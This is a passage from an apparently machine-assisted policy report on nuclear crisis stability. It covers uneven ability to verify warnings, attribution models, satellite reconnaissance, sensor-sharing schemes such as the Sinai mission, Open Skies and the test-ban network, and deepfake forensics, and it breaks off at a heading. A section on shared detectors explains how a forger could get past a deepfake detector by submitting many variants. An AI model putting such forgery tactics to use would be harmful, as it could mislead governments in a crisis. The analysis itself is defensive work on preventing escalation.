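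The behavior of the teams with an exploit is more relevant, because good satellite images can inspire similar confidence by helping an attacker find the weapons it would have to destroy. Suppose a rival has 20 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 20 is then 12 percent, but it rises to 82 percent if the chance for each launcher is 99 percent. A leader who would never attack at 12 percent might be tempted at 82 percent. If the analysts were slightly overconfident and the true figure for each launcher was 95 percent, the chance of destroying all 20 would be only 36 percent.

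Sensors that locate weapons create much more of this danger than sensors that check a warning. A second radar that detects no incoming missiles gives its owner no new targets. Helping a weak state confirm missile warnings therefore carries less of this risk than giving it detailed images of its rival's launchers.

In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) argues that a state is more likely to escalate deliberately if it is certain a cyberattack will disable a rival's nuclear forces, and more likely to escalate inadvertently if it is uncertain about what is happening. She considers the most dangerous attacks to be those that corrupt data and so destroy operators' trust in it. A state with many varied sensors can spot and discard a false reading from one of them, although the centers that combine the readings then become tempting targets. She makes an exception for sensors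 that are a state's only source of early warning. A state with poor verification capacity is likely to depend on such a sensor.

Schneider also thinks, based on the wargame and the American and Soviet record, that people have so far been overly cautious about nuclear false alarms. But most of the alarms in that record came when no confrontation was under way. She is more worried about North Korea, which she thinks could easily be pushed into striking first if it doubted its control over its forces. The exposed teams in the wargame held back against an equal opponent, but North Korea faces a far stronger one.

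### When better attribution weakens deterrence

A government's rivals may also react badly when its information improves. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model this as a game between one defender and several possible attackers. They had cyberattacks in mind, but a missile fired by an unidentified submarine creates the same difficulty in identifying the attacker.

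In the game, one of the attackers may by chance get an opportunity to attack and must decide whether to take it. The defender then receives an imperfect signal of whether an attack occurred and who was responsible. The defender gains by punishing the guilty and loses by punishing the innocent, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough that a state is guilty. An attacker weighs the benefit of attacking against how much attacking raises its risk of punishment, since the defender may punish it even if it has done nothing.

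The defender can make three kinds of error. It can receive a false alarm, miss an attack (a detection failure) or blame the wrong attacker (misidentification).

Iran at first failed to detect Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at its Natanz plant. Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage until European security researchers found the worm. Iran could not retaliate for an attack it had not noticed, so its poor ability to detect the worm probably kept the dispute calmer for a while. Misidentifying an attacker can be more dangerous than missing an attack. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, the Pentagon discovered intrusions into its networks that came through Abu Dhabi. It initially blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

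In the model, if one state attacks more often, the defender suspects it more after any signal and suspects the other states less, so those states can attack with less fear of punishment.

Baliga and colleagues prove that reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. The defender can take each remaining alarm more seriously, and states are less likely to be punished for doing nothing, so they have less reason to attack. Detecting more attacks also helps if the defender identifies the new ones correctly, or if detection improves without affecting identification. But the defender is better off missing an attack than detecting it but being too unsure of the culprit to retaliate. The culprit escapes punishment either way, and the ambiguous evidence also makes the defender less certain when someone else attacks.

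Better detection can backfire if the newly detected attacks are hard to trace to an attacker. In an invented example, Israel and Saudi Arabia might attack Iran, which retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. When it detects an Israeli attack, the evidence always points to Israel, but when it detects a Saudi attack, the evidence points to Israel half the time. Evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia is therefore conclusive, and evidence pointing to Israel is correct 76 percent of the time, so Iran retaliates in both cases. The threat of retaliation limits Israel to attacking at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia to 50 percent.

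Now suppose Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but the evidence from them points to Saudi Arabia. Evidence against Saudi Arabia is then no longer conclusive, so Iran stops retaliating on it, and Saudi Arabia begins to attack at every opportunity. Some of the extra Saudi attacks leave evidence pointing to Israel, so evidence against Israel is now right only 62 percent of the time. Iran stops retaliating on that evidence too, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity, so Iran no longer deters any attacks even though it detects more of them.

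Better evidence can also weaken deterrence when the defender's evidence was already good enough to act on. Suppose American analysts learn to recognize a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, but the analysts find it in just a quarter of North Korean attacks. They become more inclined to dismiss suspicious events without the code as false alarms, so North Korea can expect to get away with more attacks. In this example, it attacks at 25 percent of its opportunities before the discovery and at 33 percent afterwards.

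The same example looks better if the main worry is mistaken retaliation, as with a false missile warning. Before the discovery, the defender has a 12.5 percent chance of receiving a false alarm and retaliating for it. Afterwards the chance is 5.6 percent, because the defender acts on ambiguous evidence half as often. Whether the improvement is worth having depends on how much worse it is to suffer an attack than to punish an innocent state. Halving the rate of false alarms would avoid this trade-off. By the same calculation, it would cut attacks from 25 to 14 percent and mistaken retaliation from 12.5 to 5.7 percent.

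Baliga and colleagues also show that an attacker that can disguise itself does best to imitate a state that is already aggressive or easy to identify, because the defender will readily believe the evidence. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses in its cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In a nuclear crisis, a forger would probably frame whichever state the target already feared most.

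The harmful effects arise only if attackers know that the defender's attribution has improved, since a secret improvement can only help the defender. The game also ends after one round, so it leaves out the escalation that might follow a mistaken strike. Attribution matters less for deterring an all-out missile attack, whose origin would usually be obvious, than for deterring sabotage, cyberattacks and drone raids on nuclear forces.

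### Satellites and the prevention of surprise

Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, studied how reconnaissance satellites affected disputes between pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. Disputes with many casualties were significantly less likely if either state had satellites, and the effect was especially strong if both did. This is evidence against the strongest version of the argument that inequality makes rivals more likely to fight, in which a pair is more dangerous when only one state can watch the other than when neither can. It is compatible with a weaker version in which inequality adds some danger, but less than one side's satellites remove.

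Early and Gartzke acknowledge that this is puzzling, because satellites should help their owner to attack as well as to defend. They explain that spying from space is done openly. A human spy or a hacked network loses its value once the target discovers it, so the owner is tempted to use the secret in an attack, but a satellite keeps working when everyone knows it is there. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they argue that a government that knows its rival is watching cannot count on surprise, so the satellite's owner has less reason to pre-empt. Everyone can also see the owner's advantage, which should lead to concessions instead of war.

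This would help explain why the exploit in the wargame had the opposite effect. Its owners did not know how long their secret access would last, which gave them a reason to use it quickly.

When only one rival has satellites, only that state is reassured. It can see that no attack is coming, while the other can still be surprised and so remains afraid. That may be why the effect is stronger for pairs in which both states have satellites.

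A statistical study also has to separate the effect of satellites from the effects of everything else their owners have. Few states had satellites before the 1990s, and most of those also had nuclear weapons. Early and Gartzke say the result holds after they account for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. But serious disputes between two states are much more common than nuclear crises, and satellites that reveal an army massing over several weeks may do little to help a leader who has ten minutes to judge a missile warning.

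Transparency does not always prevent an attack either. In an article on Ukraine for Good Authority, the same two scholars argued that Russia could not seize much more of the country covertly. They were right, since commercial satellites photographed the buildup for weeks, but Russia still invaded in February 2022.

The early Cold War shows that a one-sided advantage in verification can calm the side that has it and alarm the other. In the late 1950s many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. American spy satellites, which first succeeded in August 1960, helped show that it had only a handful. The Soviet Union had no spy satellites yet. The discovery eased American fears, but in October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, publicly announced American superiority. Some historians think this exposure of Soviet weakness helped persuade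 Nikita Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba the following year.

A better-informed government can also calm a crisis without persuading anyone. If it knows that its rival is reacting to a false alarm, it can keep its bombers on the ground, postpone an exercise or leave its own launchers in their garrisons. The rival will then receive fewer alarming reports, even if it doesn't believe a denial. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, thinks that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understood its risks better. Any such benefit depends on the better-informed side wanting to end the crisis, because it could use the same information to press its advantage.

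### Politics and doctrine

What leaders already think of a rival can affect how they interpret a warning as much as a sensor does. Suppose two governments' warning sensors, of the quality described earlier, have just reported an attack. One government had put the chance of an attack at 1 percent, but it has a second sensor that detects nothing. The other has no second sensor but had put the chance at only 1 in 2,000. Both now put the chance at about 5 percent. A change in relations that makes an attack seem twenty times less likely therefore lowers the estimated chance about as much as a second sensor that detects nothing. But governments can rarely repair relations during a crisis, while a sensor keeps working.

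Verification is less urgent for governments that plan to retaliate only after an attack lands. A government can adopt such a policy faster than it can build a satellite network, provided it is confident that some of its weapons would survive.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports an experiment on how much leaders' choices depend on technical knowledge about a rival. The experiment consisted of two crisis simulations in early 2023 with 29 players, all with at least ten years of experience in national security. The players represented a nuclear-armed state whose ally was under threat from a nuclear-armed rival, and the designers scripted the rival to escalate in each of three rounds. Some players had an estimate of how extensively the rival used AI in its military and intelligence systems, while the others knew only that it used AI.

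Both groups responded to the initial crisis with a similar mix of diplomacy, economic pressure and military moves. Neither the average severity of their choices nor their assessments of the risk of nuclear escalation in the later rounds differed significantly. However, the players who lacked the estimate chose more mid-level moves to probe the rival. These made up 60 percent of their first-round choices, against 36 percent in the other group.

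In the third round, the rival struck satellites, early-warning radars and airfields. Players who knew about its AI retaliated with limited strikes, while those who did not chose a heavier conventional response, arguing that they had to escalate to de-escalate. The difference was statistically significant.

The players in the CSIS simulations became more aggressive when they knew less, whereas exposure had made the wargame's players more cautious. The most likely reason is that the CSIS players were unsure what the rival could do and how it would react, while the exposed teams doubted that their own weapons would work. A state that cannot verify intelligence is usually unsure about its rival, so the CSIS result gives some support to the argument that unequal ability to verify is destabilizing. But the experiment had so few players that it could reliably have detected only very large differences.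 Finding none in the players' strategy or their estimates of nuclear risk is therefore weak evidence that politics overrides technology.

In simulations by the researcher Leo Keay, politics plays a larger role. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Keay describes giving a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then having it play out crises hundreds of times, including a US-China war over Taiwan in 2030. The side that used nuclear weapons first usually did so when it was about to lose the regional conventional war, not when the survival of the state was at stake.

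If real governments behave this way, good verification might not stop them, because accurate information would confirm that they were losing. Keay found the same pattern in exercises with human players. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model had already been given lessons from wargames.

In the AI Frontiers article *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) argues that no government will let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. He says political leaders are too confident in their own judgment to give up the decision, and a democratic leader who proposed doing so would face public outrage. He notes that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 to keep the decision in human hands, and that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. He thinks research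 money would be better spent studying the AI arms race, misperception and faster weapons.

Two of those three concerns are largely about verification. Singer warns that deepfakes have already misled leaders of nuclear-armed states, and that maneuvering hypersonic missiles can evade sensors for longer and leave less than ten minutes for a decision. Although he doubts that AI will choose war, he is sure that bad information could lead people to do so.

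He may be too sure that leaders would never hand over control. The Soviet Union built the dead hand, an automated system for launching a retaliatory strike, and some of the exposed teams in the cyber wargame also chose automation. Those players risked nothing, and they were arranging retaliation in advance, not letting a machine start a war. But a government that doubts it would receive a correct report in time has a strong reason to make such arrangements, and a false report could then trigger them.

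## Sharing sensors, warning data and forensic tools

Since the 1970s, governments have tried several times to give rivals warnings and images those rivals could not collect themselves. Some of these schemes ran for years and others never opened. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, is about limits on weapons, but it also explains much of this pattern. Two rivals would usually both benefit from agreeing to build fewer weapons. Each must check that the other complies, but access that proves compliance can also show a potential attacker where the remaining weapons are and how to destroy them. An agreement is possible only if some amount of access reassures one side without endangering the other.

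Suppose one government will trust a deal only if it can see 60 percent of its rival's bases, but the rival believes that revealing more than 40 percent would invite an attack. They cannot agree, even though both want to. A sensor that detected cheating from outside a base might cut the access needed to 30 percent, which would make a deal possible. One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where inspections thorough enough to prove that Iraq had disarmed would also have made the regime easier to attack.

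Governments that share warning data risk revealing more about their sensors than about their weapons. A rival that receives the data learns what the sender's satellites can detect and, from the gaps, what they miss. A government that accepts the data may have to admit how little its own sensors detect.

### Monitoring in the Sinai

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. When Israel agreed in January 1974 to pull back from the Suez Canal, the United States promised both sides aerial photographs of the area from flights about every ten days to two weeks, according to the text in the Center for Israel Education's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the U.S. Government and the Government of Israel* (2015).

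A second agreement, in September 1975, required Israel to leave the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main route for armored forces across the Sinai Peninsula. *Sensors in the Sinai* (Vannoni, 1998) quotes Israel's defense minister, Shimon Peres, complaining during the negotiations that Israel needed twelve hours' warning of an attack and would have only six. Israel wanted to keep its listening station in the Giddi Pass. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, agreed on condition that Egypt had a station facing it, and the United States provided $13 million to build and equip one. The United States narrowed the gap by giving Egypt, the weaker side, its own sensors, though Vannoni thinks the Israeli station was probably still better.

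American civilians watched the entrances to the passes. They installed 200 to 300 sensors that detected ground vibrations, sound, metal and the weight of vehicles, and used binoculars and night scopes to identify whatever had set them off. The sensors were unclassified models that the United States was willing to export, so using them in front of both armies revealed very little. When the operators saw a violation, a State Department officer signed a report and sent it to Israel, Egypt and the United Nations at the same time, and it could arrive within five minutes. The Americans only reported violations, and CIA's *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission* notes that UN peacekeepers were responsible for enforcing the rules.

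The sensors went off about 200 times a day, mostly because of permitted traffic, wildlife and Bedouin herders. In almost four years the operators reported 90 violations, of which they attributed 67 to Israel and 2 to Egypt. That is roughly one violation for every 3,200 alarms, so the operators spent most of their effort finding out what had caused each alarm. Early on, Egypt feared that fighting had resumed when it heard Israeli small-arms practice, and Israel feared the same when it heard Egyptian construction blasting. The Americans quickly explained the noise in both cases. The system cost $92.7 million and closed in January 1980, when Israel's withdrawal under the 1979 peace treaty made it unnecessary.

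The photographs caused more trouble, because the United States chose what to hand over. Israel claimed that Egypt had at least six more battalions than the eight the agreement allowed, while UN observers, relying partly on American intelligence, counted three extra and later only one. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz accused the Americans of deliberately blurring the pictures. The American and Israeli governments eventually blamed clouds, and Israeli officers began to interpret the pictures alongside American officers, according to JTA's *U.S., Israel to Jointly Interpret Satellite Photographs of Sinai*.

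The Sinai system is the best evidence that sharing can work between enemies, but its conditions were unusual. Congressional auditors who visited in 1977 concluded that the American presence mattered more than the surveillance. Both governments wanted American support, and both feared an army that would take hours to cross a desert. The system also depended on continued American effort. A multinational force took over the monitoring in 1982, and American flights over the Sinai continued. In July 2025, Israel Hayom's *US stops Egypt oversight, Israeli official* (2025) reported that the flights had stopped in October 2023. Its sources were Israeli officials who wanted the flights resumed, and the force does not discuss its missions publicly.

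### France's satellite agency

In 1978 only the United States and the Soviet Union had satellites that could monitor military forces in detail around the world. France proposed that the United Nations create an agency to do this for every state. According to the French Government's memorandum (1978), the agency would start by interpreting images from states that already had satellites, then build stations to receive those satellites' data directly, and finally launch its own satellites. It would help monitor disarmament treaties and could investigate a state that another government considered a threat.

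*Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn, 1987) quotes one government that supported the plan. The government argued that, in a crisis, the superpowers might misread their own images because they expected the worst of each other, and so start a war by mistake. It said a separate source of images could give a less biased judgment and act as "a sort of international safety net". This is an early argument for a neutral examiner of intelligence.

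The United States called the proposed satellite monitoring agency "neither feasible nor desirable". It expected endless disputes over who would control the images, and pointed out that interpreting them might depend on information from other secret sources. The Soviet Union objected to monitoring that was not tied to a disarmament agreement. In 1978 the General Assembly approved a preliminary study by 121 votes to none, with the United States and the Soviet bloc among the 18 abstentions. The United Nations report *The Implications of Establishing an International Satellite Monitoring Agency* found no legal obstacle. In December 1982 the Assembly asked for practical arrangements by 126 votes to 9, with 11 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security*, 1982), and this time the Soviet Union voted against.

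Almost every government liked the idea, but the agency could not begin without images from the two superpowers, neither of which liked it. Even with more support, the agency would have needed the consent of the state it was investigating, which a government preparing to attack would have refused. The Security Council could have overridden a refusal, but either superpower could have vetoed the investigation.

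In the early 1990s the Western European Union, a defense alliance, created a narrower version, a satellite center in Spain that the European Union took over in 2002. The center interprets images for member governments, which are on friendly terms and share the costs and results.

### Open Skies

In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called the proposal a "bald espionage plot" and said its only purpose could be to choose the moment for an attack. His objection was an early statement of the trade-off between transparency and security.

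A wider version became the Open Skies Treaty in 1992, after the Cold War had ended. It took effect in 2002 and had 34 members at its height. Unarmed aircraft could fly over all of a member's territory at 72 hours' notice. The observed state could inspect the aircraft beforehand and put its own officers on board. The treaty limited photographs to a resolution of 30 centimeters, sharp enough to recognize a tank. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that any member could buy the images from any flight. A small state without satellites could therefore study a neighbor's bases.

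These rules addressed two of Khrushchev's worries, because every member knew exactly how much the cameras could reveal and the same limit applied to everyone. The treaty was also useful in crises that unfolded over days or weeks. In December 2018 the United States and several allies flew over Ukraine eleven days after Russia had seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait. A flight at three days' notice cannot help verify a missile warning, but it can help establish whether an army is massing.

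The United States left the Open Skies Treaty on November 22, 2020. *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) quotes Secretary of State Mike Pompeo's explanation that Russia was violating its obligations. Russia had limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and had barred flights close to its border with Georgia. The Biden administration decided not to return, and Russia then left too, according to *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty* (Rammer, 2021). Russia's withdrawal took effect on December 18, 2021 (Graef, *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*). Russia had also worried that the remaining members would pass images of its territory to the United States, which Russia could no longer fly over. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021) says that when the United States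 left, it stopped sharing data collected by others.

The Open Skies Treaty still has 32 members, but the United States and Russia, which have the largest nuclear arsenals, have left. The United States lost little by leaving because its satellites could often take equal or better pictures. Most members have little or no access to satellites, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. The members that most need a sharing scheme can do little to stop its most capable member from leaving when that member gains least from it.

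### The test-ban network

The CTBTO's monitoring network is the largest system for sharing sensor data among governments that do not trust each other. The test-ban treaty provides for 321 stations and 16 laboratories, and about 90 percent of them are working.

Most of the stations (170) are seismic. An underground explosion sends out compressional waves, which travel through the Earth's upper mantle at about 8 kilometers a second, and slower shear waves, which travel at about 4.5. At a station 1,000 kilometers away, the shear waves arrive about 97 seconds after the compressional ones. This delay gives the distance to the explosion, and the distances from several stations give its location. An explosion pushes outward in every direction and produces strong compressional waves, while an earthquake, in which rock slides along a fault, usually produces relatively stronger shear and surface waves.

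The other stations detect explosions in places where seismometers do poorly, or help establish whether an explosion was nuclear. Eleven listen for explosions in the oceans and 60 detect very low-pitched sound in the atmosphere. Another 80 filter the air for radioactive particles, and half of these are also designed to detect radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out of an underground test. Only the radioactive evidence can prove that an explosion was nuclear, but it arrives slowly. After North Korea's test in February 2013, a station in Japan detected xenon 55 days later. The isotope xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days, so only around one part in 1,400 was left.

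Each station signs its data digitally to make tampering detectable and sends it to a center in Vienna, which passes the raw data and its own analysis to every state that has signed the treaty. The treaty leaves governments to judge whether an event was a test, and a government that distrusts the center's analysts can run its own calculation on the same data. The network reveals almost nothing that could help an attacker, because it monitors the ground and the air, not military forces. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, though the events behind the American accusation against China in 2026 were too small for it to identify.

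The network has two weaknesses that matter in a crisis. First, host governments run the stations on their territory and can stop sending data. In August 2019, days after an explosion at a Russian missile range on the White Sea, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting, and Moscow said that sending the data was voluntary. Second, India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed the treaty, so three nuclear-armed states with low verification capacity have no right to the data. If a forger claimed that a nuclear weapon had exploded in Kashmir, the network would within minutes have excellent evidence of whether this was true, but neither India nor Pakistan would be entitled to it.

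### Warning centers for Washington and Moscow

Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share information about missile launches. Russia's satellites were failing, and the Norwegian rocket had shown three years earlier how a harmless launch could alarm Moscow. The Pentagon then proposed a temporary center in Colorado in case the year-2000 date change made computers issue false warnings (Garamone, 1999, *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center*). NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia interrupted the talks in spring 1999, and the two defense ministers signed the agreement that September (Kozaryn, 1999, *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data*).

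From late December 1999 to mid-January 2000, Russian officers sat beside Americans at Peterson Air Force Base to watch for missile launches. Each crew had three officers from each country and two translators, with a dedicated telephone line to Moscow. NORAD supplied the data. For each launch, the Russians would learn the time, starting point, direction, type of booster, time and place of impact, and whether there was one missile or several. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) reported that the crews detected three short-range Scud missiles that Russian forces fired into Chechnya, though the arrangement covered only launches of 500 kilometers or more.

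The center closed on schedule without having to resolve a false alarm. The two militaries had worked in the same room while their governments quarreled over Chechnya, but the sharing went mostly one way. Russia refused to supply electronic data and offered only to pass on information by telephone. Some analysts told the newspaper that Moscow did not want the Americans to learn how far its warning system had decayed.

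In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Both sides would report their own launches, launches by other countries that could threaten either of them or be misread, and space launches. *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* (Steinbruner 2001) reports that each country would process the data first and pass on only the results, in "near real time, if possible". Russia would receive about the same information the United States already gave its allies.

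The reports would have been crude. They would have given a missile's direction only to the nearest degree, which over a flight of 8,000 kilometers can move the projected landing point by about 50 kilometers. They would have included no margins of error, so Russian officers would have struggled to compare them with their own readings. They would also have indicated only whether one object or several had been launched. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov doubted an alarm partly because it showed just five missiles, but a report of "multiple" could mean five missiles or five hundred.

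A bigger problem was that Russia would depend on the United States for word of an American attack. In the earlier example, a government's single sensor has raised its estimate of an attack to 49 percent. If an innocent rival would report "no launch" 99 percent of the time and an attacking rival 95 percent of the time, that report lowers the estimate only to 48 percent. If the rival instead shared raw sensor data that an attacker could fake only one time in ten, the estimate would fall to about 9 percent. Steinbruner therefore wanted the two countries to share the raw output of their sensors and the methods for interpreting it. He accepted that this would largely end America's ability to launch a surprise attack on Russia, and thought the United States safer without it.

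The center never opened. The new administration of George W. Bush put the agreement under review, and by June 2001 the building was reportedly abandoned. The two governments argued for years about whether Americans working on the project should pay Russian taxes and accept liability for damage. A settlement over another project raised hopes in 2006, but the following spring Russian officials said that Moscow would not reveal details of its warning system if the United States put missile interceptors in Poland (Arms Control Association, *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*, 2007). Washington later offered to share warning data at centers in Moscow or near Brussels, as part of a package meant to ease Russian concerns about missile defense, but this also failed (National Academies). A determined president might have resolved the tax and liability disputes. The dispute over interceptors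 was about the trade-off itself, since information about Russia's warning system would be more dangerous in the hands of a country that was also building defenses against Russian missiles.

Steinbruner also described a plan for two jointly built infrared satellites that would observe each launch from different angles to calculate the missile's path in three dimensions. Both countries would have received the same data from equipment they had designed together. The United States canceled the project in 2004 before either satellite flew.

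Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, doubts that these measures would have made an accidental launch less likely. He thinks Russian officers had adapted to a poor warning system by distrusting it, and that a sudden repair would raise their confidence in the system faster than it improved the system's accuracy. Linking two complex systems could also cause unforeseen failures. If one side's sensors showed an attack and the other's data did not, a crisis would be a very bad time to find out which was wrong. Sensors placed beside a rival's missile silos might create suspicion if they stopped sending data.

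Steinbruner shared part of this worry, calling a center that worked in peacetime and failed in a crisis "a potential catastrophe waiting to happen". But Podvig's objections apply much less to sharing that starts years before a crisis. Officers who compare two sets of data every day learn how often the sets differ and why. A permanent feed also avoids the suspicion that a rival's sudden offer of data could arouse, because it runs whether or not an attack is coming. Podvig's point about misplaced confidence is harder to answer, since a shared feed will have been tested on ordinary launches but never on an attack.

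### Proposals to share forensic tools

Deepfakes have prompted new proposals, but governments have acted on few of them. In 2023 OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on confidence-building measures, steps that let rivals check or predict each other's conduct. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) list measures that include provenance records, watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI-generated content), and sharing datasets and tests. They expect states to resist anything that exposes their abilities. But they think companies can share safety research without revealing how to build a more powerful model, and note that AI companies already publish some of their work on provenance.

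*How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia*, published in Modern Diplomacy two months after the fighting of May 2025, proposed that India and Pakistan check suspect material together, agree on technical standards for AI-generated content, and develop a shared version of Vastav AI, an Indian deepfake detector. Adan Mirza, the doctoral student in Islamabad who wrote it, suggested that this work could be run through a body to which both countries belong, such as the IAEA or the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security group led by China and Russia. Mirza also suggested that academics and engineers from both sides meet unofficially first. Neither government had a system for passing suspect files to the other.

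The IAEA has the better reputation for technical judgment of the two hosts, but its expertise is in nuclear material, and it would have to hire people who could examine a video. India might not trust the Shanghai group, given China's close ties with Pakistan. More generally, Shaw and colleagues think emerging technology opens new paths to security cooperation, but they formally recommend that Congress set up a commission and make it easier for the government to work with private innovators.

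Two existing efforts come closer to what these proposals need. The human rights organization WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspect files from journalists and fact-checkers to volunteer specialists and shares their findings. In 2023 it examined two recordings that an Indian state politician had dismissed as fabricated. The specialists were more confident in the authenticity of the second recording than of the first, which was noisier. TrueMedia, an American nonprofit that had offered a free deepfake detector during the 2024 elections, closed in January 2025 and published its software for anyone to use.

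Giving governments a copy of a detector is riskier than testing files for them, because a forger can use the copy for practice. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of fake videos, and a forger with a copy makes 20 slightly different versions of the same fake. If each version's chance of getting through is independent, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. With 100 versions it is over 99 percent. In practice the versions would share some flaws, so the chances would be lower, but a forger can also train a generator directly against the detector. A laboratory that kept the software and accepted only three files from each government per day would cut the forger's chance in a day to 14 percent. It could also withhold numerical scores, so that the forger would learn less from each failed attempt.

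Sharing reference data is sometimes less risky. If India and Pakistan exchanged weekly logs of their power grids' frequencies, neither would reveal anything of military value, and both could use the logs in a crisis to date suspect recordings by their electrical hum. Recordings of senior officers' voices are less suitable because they would help forgers clone the voices as well as help analysts detect the clones. Many generals have already given enough public speeches that this additional risk is small. Past satellite images of missile bases would be the most useful data for judging whether a dispersal is unusual, but sharing them would show the rival which bases the owner photographs and how often.

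The need for such archives has long been known. A CIA review of a Middle East ceasefire stressed the need to have baseline data ready before the first violations. It also listed disclosing sources and trusting another country's intelligence among the problems of monitoring a ceasefire.

### Which designs answer which problems

Any sharing scheme can fail if it reveals what the giver can see, helps forgers, exposes a weakness or does not earn the receiver's trust. The table gives a judgment of how well each design avoids these problems.

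| Design | Reveals what the giver can see | Helps forgers | Receiver may not trust it | Exposes weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processed launch reports | Little | No | Yes, because it cannot check them | Yes, if both sides must contribute |
| Raw data from the giver's own sensors | A great deal | Slightly, by showing what normal data looks like | Less, because it can test the data | The giver's blind spots |
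| Simple sensors run by an outsider | Little | No | Only if it distrusts the outsider | Little |
| A detector handed over as software | Little | Yes | Yes, unless it can inspect the code | No |
| A joint laboratory that keeps the software | Little | Little, if it limits requests | Less, because its own staff take part | Requests show what a side cannot check |
| Exchanged reference data | Depends on the data | Voice recordings do | Less, if it can compare samples | Gaps in an archive |
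| A common provenance standard | Nothing | No | Yes, if the rival controls the keys | No |

Processed reports are most useful for launches by third countries. The United States has no motive to hide an Iranian launch from Russia, so a report of one would be easier to believe than a denial of an American launch. According to Steinbruner, Russian experts in 2001 preferred to start by sharing data on third-country launches. He pointed out that American sensors work the same way everywhere, so precise data about Iran would also show Russia how well those sensors could watch Russia. Rounded results reveal less about the sensors than raw readings do, and they may be enough for third-country missiles.

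When the receiver's suspicions are about the rival itself, it needs something it can test. The Sinai sensors and the test-ban stations met this need because their equipment was simple, its abilities were no secret, and its recordings were hard to exploit. Missile warning is harder because the best sensors are secret satellites. A modest radar designed by both sides and placed in a neutral country might be an acceptable substitute. Its data would be less precise than an American satellite's, but both sides would know what it could and could not detect.

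A joint laboratory is better suited to checking suspect recordings and videos than missile warnings, because even a quick analysis takes longer than a missile's flight. If India and Pakistan each sent three specialists to one, like the crews in Colorado, they could watch each other run the tests and would need to share very little software. Pakistan might hesitate to submit a file if that would reveal that its own experts were stuck. Requiring each side to submit several files every week, including ones it has already solved, would hide which requests were real. The laboratory would have to work at night. It would also have to report disagreements openly, because a split decision would be more informative than a forced consensus.

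None of these designs would help North Korea much, though it is probably the nuclear-armed state with the most to gain from outside data. It would not want American-run sensors on its territory and would have little reason to believe American reports. China could offer it warning data, and would have an interest in preventing a panicked launch on its border. The United States, Japan and South Korea have exchanged real-time warning data on North Korean missiles since December 2023. This helps the three allies avoid mistakes, but it leaves North Korea even further behind.

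## Hotlines, launch notices and authenticated messages

A government that cannot check an alarm with its own sensors can ask its rival about it. This helps only if the rival answers and the government can confirm who sent the answer, though the rival may still lie.

### Direct lines

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Nikita Khrushchev broadcast one of his replies to President Kennedy on Radio Moscow because the usual channels were too slow. Schelling and others had already called for a direct link, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Atlas of Crisis Communications*. In June 1963, Washington and Moscow signed an agreement to build one.

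The Washington–Moscow hotline has always carried text, although popular accounts describe it as a red telephone. Text gives translators time and leaves a record. Each side originally encrypted its messages with random keys on tape, used each key once, and delivered the tapes through embassies, so neither had to show the other its secret codes.

The hotline was useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, during the Six-Day War. President Johnson sent a message explaining that American aircraft were flying toward the area only to investigate. Soviet officers could compare the message with what they saw on radar, so they did not have to rely on his word alone.

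The Institute for Security and Technology points out that some pairs of nuclear states have no direct line between their leaders or militaries, and that no line links more than two nuclear states. North Korea stopped answering South Korea's regular hotline calls in April 2023.

### Launch notices

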